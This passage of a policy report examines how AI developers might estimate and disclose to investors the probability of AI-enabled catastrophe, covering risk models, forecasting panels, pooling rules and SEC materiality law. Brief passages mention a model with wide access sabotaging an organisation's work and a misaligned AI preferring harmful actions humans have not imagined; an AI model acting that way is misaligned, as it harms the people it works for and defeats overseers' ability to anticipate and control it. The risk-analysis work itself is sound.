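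Going from 25% to 65% multiplies a scenario's total by 2.6 if nothing else changes. That is small compared with the disagreement among the experts, only seven of whom answered every question.

SaferAI then extended this to whole scenarios in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The researchers list combinations of attacker, target and attack, of which there were 560 in their cyber example, and keep a small number that are realistic and that AI might change. For each one they estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage, first for a world without AI and then for AI at several levels of ability. As a check, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities sent to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This was only one reviewer, but the result suggests that a specialist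 can catch a badly wrong probability in a familiar field.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. In its fully worked example, gangs of about ten people hold small and medium-sized companies to ransom. Without AI, a gang has a 60% chance of getting into the network, then a 50% chance of running its software, 70% of gaining higher privileges, 65% of spreading to other machines and 80% of carrying out the final encryption. Multiplying these by the chances for a few easier steps gives each attempt a 6.4% chance of success. Ten gangs, each making 200 attempts a year and doing about $0.8 million of damage per success, cause losses of about $102 million a year.

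For attackers with AI, the researchers mostly got their estimates from a language model playing experts such as a malware analyst or a threat intelligence analyst. They drew 100,000 random combinations of the estimates.

| Yearly losses from this type of ransomware | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the AI of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
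| With AI that has mastered the benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

For the AI of late 2025, the high figure is about 200 times the low one. The most likely figure is close to the $102 million figure without AI, but the calculations differ, so the similarity isn't evidence that AI has no effect. AI raised the average loss in seven of the nine scenarios. Human experts who estimated the ransomware scenario expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

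These results also don't measure what a company would need to disclose. The $102 million comes from about 128 successful attacks a year, none of which comes close to California's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe, let alone $10 billion. Even total losses of $1.75 billion could come entirely from small attacks. The researchers acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount, and suggest modelling rare, extreme losses separately. Their estimates also cover attackers using any developer's AI, so a company would still need to work out its own share.

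### Bands instead of exact probabilities

Wisakanto and colleagues doubt that exact probabilities make sense for events with so little history. In their framework, an assessor examines an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and traces how each could lead to harm in society. The assessor uses test results, theory and expert opinion to assign each risk a severity band and a likelihood band. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and likelihood levels numbered from 0 to 8. A workbook combines the answers into a report card, along with the written reasoning and assumptions.

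According to Murray and colleagues' summary, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest estimating the likelihood from a chain of only three links: the chance that the capability exists, the chance that somebody misuses it if it does, and the chance that harm follows if they do. The bands reflect how little anybody knows, but they widen quickly when multiplied. If an assessor can place each link only within a factor of ten, the product could span a thousandfold range, such as 0.001% to 1%.

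Investors could still use a tenfold range, though a thousandfold range would be hard to use. If the loss were $15 billion, a likelihood between 0.01% and 0.1% would mean an expected loss between $1.5 million and $15 million, and a sensitivity table could show both ends.

### The scenario nobody thought of

All of these methods add up the probabilities of the scenarios on a list, so the total leaves out any disaster that isn't listed. The total is therefore not an upper bound, however good the individual links are. In the invented example, 0.2% is the estimated probability of four kinds of catastrophe, and a fifth kind could be more likely than all four together. Murray and colleagues accept that a wholly new type of AI-enabled attack would need a different approach from theirs.

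The problem is probably worse for AI than for reactors because an AI system, unlike a pump, may find a route to its objective that its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the assessor's task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Human attackers also look for weaknesses the defenders have missed.

The most developed reply is to keep writing scenarios. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined and those nobody has imagined. It proposes an institution that would steadily move events from the third group to the second. One team would write a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate its likelihood and cost. The institution would publish the story with the revised estimates, and the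 writers would start on another.

The idea comes from American terrorism insurance. In one exercise, a government programme asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. No such attack had happened, but insurers could use the location, the quantity of explosive and the wind direction to work out which of their policies it would affect.

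The mathematics uses a Lévy process, a quantity that changes over time through steady drift, small random movements and sudden jumps, with each period independent of the ones before. In a simplified notation:

*X*(*t*) = *αt* + *σw*(*t*) − (*Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_*N*(*t*))

Here *αt* is the drift and *σw*(*t*) is the small movements. *N*(*t*) is the number of catastrophes up to time *t*, and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. The speculation process covers only the jumps. For each type of catastrophe, the underwriters supply a frequency *λ* (the average number a year) and an average loss *ξ*, so the expected loss per year is *λ* × *ξ*. Independent Lévy processes add up to another Lévy process, so analysts can estimate each type separately and sum the results.

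For example, if *λ* is 0.01 events a year and *ξ* is $20 billion per event, the expected loss is $200 million a year. If 30% of these events would do at least $10 billion of damage, the chance of one that large is about 0.3% a year. A company's disclosure would need to give the yearly chance of a loss above a given size, which requires knowing the whole distribution of possible losses as well as the average.

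Carpenter and colleagues also calculate how much an analyst understates the expected loss by not speculating. If the analyst notices an imagined risk with probability *π*, the understatement is (1 − *π*) × *λ* × *ξ*. When *π* is 25%, the analyst misses $150 million of the $200 million expected loss. But the formula measures the gap from the underwriters' own estimate, which could be wrong, and the model assumes that the underwriters' errors in judging losses average out to zero. The paper contains no estimate of AI risk, so nobody can yet compare its results with SaferAI's.

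Writing more stories can also push the total too high. If underwriters are reluctant to give any vivid story less than 0.01% a year, a hundred stories add up to about 1%, however far-fetched they are. Carpenter and colleagues hope that separating the underwriters from the writers will make the underwriters more sceptical, but concede that this fails if both groups are too anxious. They also point out that a misaligned AI might prefer harmful actions that humans have not imagined, so they suggest keeping some stories secret. A company that did this could publish its total but not all the stories behind it.

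Broader links are another way to cover what the list leaves out. An expert who estimates the chance that a state's hackers "get in" can allow for methods that nobody has named. Murray and colleagues recognise that every time they split a link into specific routes, they lose some of the routes they didn't think of. But a broad link is harder to check, and at the extreme it becomes a guess about the whole catastrophe again.

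Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving ample room in the estimate for unknown risks. A company with 0.2% from its listed scenarios might add 0.1% for everything else. No calculation can justify the 0.1%, so the company should state it separately, so that readers can replace it with their own figure. The company could base it partly on a record of how many of each year's serious incidents and near misses followed a scenario from the previous year's list. If half of them did not, the 0.1% would look too small, because it is only half of the listed total.

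The nuclear regulator worked around this problem by relying less on total risk estimates and more on comparisons. If the same scenarios are missing from the estimates before and after a change to a plant, the omissions mostly cancel out. An AI company can use such comparisons to choose between two safeguards, but they are less helpful to shareholders, who need to know how large the risk is.

### What a developer's risk report already supplies

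In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated February, the company assessed its activities as a whole, concentrating on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. Its summary contains these conclusions:

| Danger | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|
| A model with wide access in an organisation sabotages its work | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automates research and development in key fields | Very low |
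| Individuals or small groups make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| Better-resourced groups make new types | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The ratings rank the dangers roughly, but "very low" could mean 1% or one in a million, and a reader cannot add the four ratings together. Anthropic also uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense, for harms such as existential threats, and covers the numerical thresholds in laws such as California's in separate documents.

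Anthropic says it chose a small number of particularly salient risks for the list. The four do not include a cyberattack by criminals, the scenario SaferAI has modelled most thoroughly. A company that converted the four ratings into probabilities and added them up would therefore leave out a well-known danger.

For each danger, Anthropic assesses how much its systems add to the risk from other developers and what the risk would be if every developer had similar models and practices. Neither is the company-attributable risk, which counts a catastrophe that the company's model helped cause even if a rival's model would have helped just as much.

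For known weapons, the probability would depend on the model's knowledge, its safeguards, how many people try to make a weapon, their chance of making and releasing one, and the number of deaths. The summary has evidence on the first two. Tests found that Opus 4.6 knows a lot about biology and chemistry, and Anthropic pays outsiders to look for ways around its safeguards. The summary gives no figures for how many people would try, how often they would succeed or how many would die.

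More tests of the usual kind would not fill these gaps. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) surveyed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, 14 of them with a principled justification. In the rest, a failure counts the same whether it would embarrass somebody or kill thousands. Some researchers have begun to connect biological tests to outcomes. They ask, for example, how much the risk of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist would grow if AI enabled another 10% of science undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza.

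History puts only a loose upper limit on the probability. If the yearly probability of a certain kind of attack has stayed constant, thirty years without one shows, with 95% confidence, that it is below about 10%. That limit is almost no help to a company trying to decide between 0.01% and 1%.

The developer is best placed to estimate how often attackers get past its safeguards. SaferAI's cyber models leave this step out by assuming that attackers have full use of the AI. If tests showed that only one serious attacker in five gets that access, the developer could multiply SaferAI's AI-assisted success rate by 0.2, provided the attackers who get through are no more skilled than the rest. It could use police and insurance records as a starting point for estimating the number of attackers and the damage they do. No such records exist for sabotage by a model, so nearly every estimate there would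 have to come from somebody's judgement.

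## Asking experts and forecasters for the probability

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from informed people and combining them. It can supply figures when there are no past catastrophes to count. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) say in *Unmitigated?* that AI systems change so quickly that even past incidents are a poor guide to future ones. A company could use elicitation to estimate the probability of the whole catastrophe or of one uncertain step in the chain of events leading to it.

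An organiser recruits a panel of experts and forecasters and writes questions precise enough that an outsider could later judge the answers. Each member writes an estimate before hearing anyone else's. The members then see each other's estimates and reasons, debate them, and revise their own. The organiser combines the revised estimates into one number.

A group's estimate can be skewed before its members discuss the question. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median of 1,321 answers was 5%. More than two years later, the audience at a Harvard event was asked nearly the same question, and the average answer was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests that the difference is probably because people worried about AI chose to attend, though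 the wording had also changed slightly and AI had advanced.

Wording can matter more than the choice of panel. When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked members of the public for the probability of human extinction, the median answer was 5% if they answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million if they answered in odds. The two versions also gave different examples of everyday probabilities, which may explain part of the gap. In the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an FRI employee expected wording to affect experts less, but nobody there could point to a test of that.

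Some forecasting questions have no obvious judge to decide the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had to decide what would count as the arrival of artificial general intelligence for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (FRI, 2026) counts the event as having happened when more than half the panel agrees that it has. This gives a definite answer, but it means the panel is forecasting its own future vote. FRI had to correct its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers noticed an error over a question framed in this way. The share of the panel that will choose a scenario can be very different from the probability of that scenario.

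### Weighting people by their record

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model to decide how much weight to give each expert's answers. Each expert first answers perhaps ten seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and a middle value that they think the true value is equally likely to fall above or below.

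The model turns these answers into two scores. Calibration is the probability that an expert whose ranges were accurate would do at least this badly by chance. Information measures how narrow the ranges are. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, but the organiser can give zero weight to anyone whose calibration is too low.

Suppose a cautious expert's ranges contain all ten true values, with five above the expert's middle estimates and five below. An overconfident expert's ranges contain only four, while three of the others fall below the ranges and three above. Their calibration scores are about 0.55 and 0.002. Even if the overconfident expert's information score is twice as high, the cautious expert gets more than 99% of the weight.

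In a Delphi study, a panel answers anonymously in several rounds, and between rounds each member sees the spread of answers and the reasons behind them. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with someone famous. However, these studies usually weight all members equally, so someone with a terrible record counts as much as someone with an excellent one.

Forecasting tournaments rank people by their performance over many questions. *Developing expert political judgment* describes four years of tournaments for American intelligence research, in which five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate daily forecasts. The best performers became known as superforecasters. Their record is mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within a year or two.

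Tournaments need a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they really believe. One such rule, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. For someone who believes the probability is 10%:

Report 10%: 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.090. Report 20%: 0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.2² = 0.100.

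Under the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between forecast and outcome, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For rare events, though, exaggerating makes little difference. Someone who believes 0.1% and reports 1% worsens their expected score by only 0.00008. The event will probably not happen under either forecast, so decades could pass before anyone could tell from the scores which forecast was more accurate.

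### Experts against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, finishing a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear war and biology. They forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams, with prizes for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining.

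| Median probability by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The AI rows show the AI experts' views. Their 12% is an annual hazard of about 0.16% if spread evenly over the 78 years, and the superforecasters' 2.1% is about 0.03%. These figures are out of date, since the participants had not seen any of the models that AI companies sell today.

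The groups had months to persuade each other, but hardly anyone changed their mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they don't expect events to prove them wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also expected other people's long-run forecasts to be higher than they were.

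The results also depend on who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that gives high priority to extinction risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Roughly half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Some participants also complained of careless answers, including higher probabilities for an event by 2030 than by 2050.

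The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) later checked the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters had given the actual results on four AI benchmarks an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely.

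Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, because the experts' errors on other subjects, such as the cost of green hydrogen, offset their better AI forecasts. Individuals in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-run risk, so the experts' better AI forecasts are little evidence that they were right about the danger. This is a problem for using Cooke's model on AI catastrophe, because the model relies on performance on seed questions to show whose other estimates to trust.

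Before that check, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had followed up the tournament with a smaller group of 22 participants, hoping that people who disagreed could at least identify what would change their minds. Some put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the others put it at 0.12%. According to FRI, they searched for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would shift their beliefs the most. A company's panel could start with such questions and skip the months of argument about 2100.

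### Eighteen risks above 10%

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. The experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. They put all 24 above 5% even with pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks.

For each risk they said they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and the researchers averaged the results. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. The catastrophic level included harms not measured in deaths, such as "authoritarian lock-in". The average probability given to that level was 16.6% for competition between developers and 12.8% for false information.

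Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 risks into one probability, because the risks are likely to be correlated and nobody asked the panel for the combined probability. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. Many of the categories also overlap. An AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

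The panel probably overrepresents people who are worried about AI. Only a fifth of the 826 invitations the researchers could track led to a completed survey, and other participants had nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as a summary of what experts believe, and acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

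The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about similar events in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a major harm event as an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave such an event a 62% probability by the end of 2050, while superforecasters gave it 70% and the public 35%. Experts thought that if one happens, there is a 25% chance it will happen by 2031. Multiplying the two expert medians gives a rough probability of 15% by 2031.

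In the Delphi study, by comparison, experts gave a 21.5% probability to catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities alone by 2030. That threshold has the same $100 billion figure but requires 1 million deaths instead of 50, so its probability should be lower, but it is higher. One study reports means and the other medians, and the Delphi experts could count intangible harms and damage that built up over several years. Even so, a company would get a very different number depending on which panel it hired.

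LEAP's members also estimated the probability of a disaster that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They gave separate estimates for slow AI progress, in which AI is a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work by 2030.

| Median expert: AI-caused catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
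| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

FRI describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which fits the lower two rows, but the increase by 2030 is about twelvefold. The speed of progress matters more to a shareholder than almost anything else the panel considered, and the panel may be poor at judging it. In spring 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year the best AI system would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

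### Combining estimates that differ a thousandfold

Suppose four panel members put the probability of a catastrophe next year at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean is about 2.8%, while the median, halfway between the middle two, is 0.55%.

Some statisticians prefer the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, *p*/(1 − *p*). The organiser multiplies the four odds, takes the fourth root, and turns the result back into a probability:

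(0.0001 × 0.001 × 0.0101 × 0.111)^(1/4) ≈ 0.00325, which is a probability of about 0.32%

The choice of pooling rule alone therefore changes the probability almost ninefold. If a catastrophe would cost the company $15 billion of earnings, as in the earlier illustration, the expected loss changes by the same factor.

| Pooling rule (invented estimates) | Probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
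| Arithmetic mean | 2.8% | $417 million |
| Median | 0.55% | $83 million |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.32% | $49 million |

The case for the arithmetic mean is that one of the four panelists may have the right model of the world, and nobody knows which. If each is equally likely to be right, the probability of catastrophe is the mean of their estimates. But nine-tenths of that mean comes from the panelist who said 10%. Without that estimate, the mean falls to 0.37%.

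The geometric mean treats a tenfold disagreement the same in either direction, which makes sense if everyone is roughly guessing the same quantity and is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. But very low answers can pull it down sharply. Without the person who said 0.01%, the result more than triples, to about 1%, and a single answer of zero makes it zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that five to eight superforecasters answered zero on each of four extinction questions in the 2022 tournament. The paper leaves these zeros out, which raises the result by ignoring the most optimistic people.

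The arithmetic mean is the better default for calculating an expected loss, for the same reason that the uncertain link in the blackout scenario needed an average. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Saeri and colleagues report means and FRI mostly reports medians, so some of the gap between their results may come from that difference. A company should also publish the individual estimates, without names, because their spread is at least as informative as the pooled figure.

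No pooling rule can remove an error that everyone shares. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes a tendency to overestimate rare events, which can carry over into pooled estimates. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, FRI notes that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero but exaggerate it when asked to think about it. Asking a panel for the probability of catastrophe may therefore inflate its estimates.

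### Why a market cannot price extinction

Prediction markets are an alternative to choosing experts and pooling their estimates. Traders buy a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 10 cents suggests a probability of about 10%. This doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect. Even someone certain that AI would kill everyone next year would have no financial reason to buy the contract.

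Survivors could collect on a smaller catastrophe, but low probabilities are still hard to price. A trader who thinks the event is impossible can buy the opposite contract, which pays $1 if nothing happens within the year. If a bank pays 4% interest and the exchange pays none on the money it holds, the trader should offer no more than about 96 cents for that contract. Nobody then has much reason to push the price of the catastrophe contract below about 4 cents, so the price wouldn't help a company choose between 0.1% and 1%. A contract on mass deaths might also reward somebody for causing them. In 2003 the US Defense Department abandoned a planned market on Middle Eastern politics after senators objected that people could bet on terrorism.

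One partial remedy is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. Doubling over 13 years is a return of about 5.5% a year after inflation, and part of that is ordinary interest. If Caplan could have earned 4% above inflation elsewhere, the terms break even at a 17% chance of doom. If he could have earned only 2%, the break-even chance is 35%. The bet shows only that Caplan put the chance below some such figure and Yudkowsky put it above. The method is far too coarse for small probabilities. Over ten years at 4%, a 0.3% chance of doom would add about 45 cents to the repayment on a $100 loan, much less than a lender would charge for the risk that the borrower doesn't pay.

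The 2022 tournament took a different approach to its long-run questions, rewarding participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say so that the organisers could pay them within months. Participants therefore earned nothing for recognising that the whole panel was wrong. Those who best predicted the others' answers gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every cause. They may have been better judges of the risks, or they may have been good at sensing a consensus.

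### Panel members who own shares

The people who know a developer's models best usually work there, and many of them hold its shares. Suppose an employee owns $2 million of shares and expects the price to fall 2% if the company publishes a probability of 3% instead of 1%. The higher figure would cost that employee $40,000. A proper scoring rule assumes that forecasters care only about their score, but a prize for accuracy is unlikely to be as large as that loss.

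On a panel of 20, a member who reports 1% instead of 3% lowers the arithmetic mean by only 0.1 percentage points. But if most of the panel holds shares, the estimates may all be wrong in the same direction. Saeri and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem, since some of their experts may have worked for organisations with a commercial interest in AI. They collected answers anonymously, reported only totals, and kept anyone with such an interest out of the design and analysis. Anonymity protects employees from angry managers, but it doesn't remove the financial incentive created by owning shares.

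Employees do not always give low estimates. Evan Hubinger posted an estimate above 10% weeks before Anthropic's share sale. Axios reported that many people saw the post as either a blunder or deliberate marketing, so outsiders may distrust an employee's number whether it is high or low. People who join an AI company because they fear AI may also start with higher estimates than most people.

Excluding employees would waste what they know. They could supply test results and explain how the safeguards work, and outsiders who own no shares in the company could then make the estimates without them present. If employees also give estimates, the company can publish the result with and without theirs. Investors would want to know about a large gap, even though it would not show who was right.

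### Smaller events, sooner, with conditions attached

The most useful example for a company to follow is the Forecasting Research Institute's study of epidemics, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters for the probability that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's answer was 0.3%. The participants then gave new estimates for 13 levels of AI capability and for several safeguards.

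| Condition | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, but with protected models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

In the last two rows, a package of safeguards lowers the estimated risk by 0.85 percentage points a year. Investors can use this estimate because a company can report whether its part of the package is in place. However, the figures cover the whole industry and include epidemics unrelated to AI.

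Conditions can also come true sooner than the panel expects. Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If the panel's forecasts are taken literally, the risk should then have risen from 0.3% to 1.5%. But a later FRI panel of 77 people again gave a median of 0.3% when asked about an outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage. Although the members and the wording were different, this suggests that people may overstate how much one test result would change their minds when a question draws attention to it.

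That later panel's forecasts were checked against a real result, which is rare, and they were wrong. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked the panel to predict the results of a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The median forecast was that 27% of those with AI would complete the three main tasks, against 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, although the groups were too small to be sure of the ranking.

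Before the trial, the middle half of the panel's estimates of the outbreak risk ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. Three months later, 65 members answered again after seeing the results and each other's forecasts. The range had narrowed considerably, and the median had fallen to 0.2%. They also estimated that if a repeat in 2026 found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median would rise to 0.7%. A company could publish conditional estimates like this before it runs a trial, and readers could check afterwards whether it had revised its figure as promised.

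Conditional estimates also let investors use their own probabilities for the conditions. Suppose a panel gives a 0.5% chance that the company's models contribute to a cyberattack doing $1 billion of damage next year if the models stay secure, and 3% if somebody steals them. An investor who thinks theft has a 2% chance gets an overall probability of 0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 3%, or 0.55%. One who thinks theft has a 20% chance gets 1%.

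An event with a 0.5% chance each year is still too rare to test the panel's accuracy. The company could add a question about attacks doing at least $100 million of damage, which might have a 10% chance a year, and score the panel on several questions of that size. But those scores would not show how much rarer a catastrophe is. If each tenfold increase in damage makes an attack five times rarer, the chance of one doing at least $10 billion of damage is 0.4% a year. The chance is 2.5% if each increase makes an attack only twice as rare, and 0.1% if it makes one ten times as rare.

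Some of the events that matter most to shareholders don't involve mass harm. LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to two of Anthropic's models. FRI ruled that this did not count, because the models were already on sale. A company writing its own question could ask for the probability that a government stops it, for 30 days or more, from selling a model to customers who provide at least a tenth of its revenue. The company could determine the answer from its own accounts within a year.

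## Whether mass harm is information that investors are owed

A company that had obtained an estimate of the probability of catastrophe could still keep it private. Whether American law requires the company to tell investors depends largely on whether the information is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

### Weighing a small chance against a total loss

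The definition comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1976. A TSC shareholder complained that the document sent to shareholders before they voted on a takeover left out facts about the buyer's influence over the company. A lower court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider it important. The justices feared that under the looser standard companies would protect themselves by burying shareholders in trivia.

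That definition is hard to apply to something that may never happen. The leading case on uncertain events is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, a manufacturer, denied three times that it was in merger talks while it was holding them. Shareholders who had sold their shares before the merger announcement sued. Basic argued that talks could not be material until the two sides had agreed on price and structure. The Court disagreed and held that materiality depends on balancing the "indicated probability" of an event against its "anticipated magnitude", in light of everything the company does.

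The justices also quoted an earlier ruling that a buyout is in effect the death of a small company, so news of one can become material earlier than news of a lesser deal. By the same reasoning, an event that would end an AI developer could be material at a much lower probability than the loss of a customer would be.

NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson, 485 U.S. 224 (1988)* describes the test as multiplying probability by magnitude, which gives these results for a company worth $100 billion:

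| Illustration (invented figures) | Chance within a year | Loss of value | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large customer leaves | 30% | $1 billion | $300 million |
| A catastrophe ends the company | 0.3% | $100 billion | $300 million |
| The same catastrophe, on a lower estimate | 0.001% | $100 billion | $1 million |

If the first risk is worth disclosing, it is hard to see why the second isn't. The third probably isn't.

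But the Court wrote of balancing probability and magnitude, and multiplying them can mislead. When the loss is total, the expected loss as a share of the company's value equals the probability. Accountants often use 5% as a first check on whether an error in the accounts is material, though the SEC's staff warned in 1999 against relying on any such percentage alone. If a court applied that 5% to expected losses, a developer could face nearly a 5% chance of destruction every year without having to disclose it. A sensible investor would want to know about such a risk, so the size of the loss has to count for more than it does in multiplication. The Court set no minimum probability for a total loss.

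A company can apply the test without a precise estimate. In merger cases, the justices suggested judging how likely the deal was from board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and actual negotiations. For an AI catastrophe, the nearest equivalents might be board papers, spending on safeguards and the results of dangerous-capability tests. Suppose a company would mention any chance of ruin above 0.01% a year, and its experts' estimates run from 0.05% to 5%. Even the lowest estimate exceeds its threshold, so it has to disclose the risk, but it doesn't have to pick a figure from the range. Probability helps determine whether the company must disclose the risk, but nothing in *Basic* requires it to publish the probability it had in mind.

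### What Items 105 and 303 require

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on the content of filings, requires a company to include a risk factors section that describes the material risks of buying its shares and briefly says how each could affect the business. It does not require probabilities. Jia noted in *The LLM Public Offering* that the SEC has no disclosure requirements specifically about modern AI risks, so a developer has to work from the general rule.

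Item 105 also discourages disclosing generic risks, meaning those that could apply to any company. The industry-wide risk of extinction is generic, because if AI killed everyone, shareholders in every company would lose their entire investment. The chance that a developer's own model helps criminals black out a region is specific to that developer, so it fits Item 105 much better.

Most companies don't write risk factors with this much care. In a February 2026 speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, Atkins recalled that when the SEC extended the section to annual reports in 2005, it expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". Since 2020, companies have had to add a summary if the section exceeds 15 pages, and many have done so without shortening the section. Anthropic's section is about six times that threshold. Atkins called risk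 factors "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers". Companies include so many risks to protect themselves against lawsuits that a reader can't infer from a warning that management thinks the event is at all likely.

Item 303 requires management, in its discussion of the company's finances, to describe known trends and uncertainties that are "reasonably likely" to have a material effect on revenue or income. The SEC places that standard above "remote" but below "more likely than not". Under its 1989 guidance, management can stay silent if it concludes that a known uncertainty is not reasonably likely to come about. If it can't reach that conclusion, it must assume that the event will happen and disclose it, unless a material effect would still not be reasonably likely.

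The same guidance says that *Basic*'s balance does not apply to Item 303, so an enormous loss does not make up for a tiny probability. A 0.3% annual chance of catastrophe is remote in the ordinary sense of the word and would probably fall outside the rule. But a company that could not tell whether the chance was 0.3% or 30% could not rule the event out as unlikely. Item 303 is better suited to smaller, likelier events, such as another government order like the one that suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

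In 2003 the SEC added that companies should consider quantifying the effects of known uncertainties where figures are reasonably available. That guidance concerns the size of the effects, so it supports publishing a sensitivity table more than publishing a probability.

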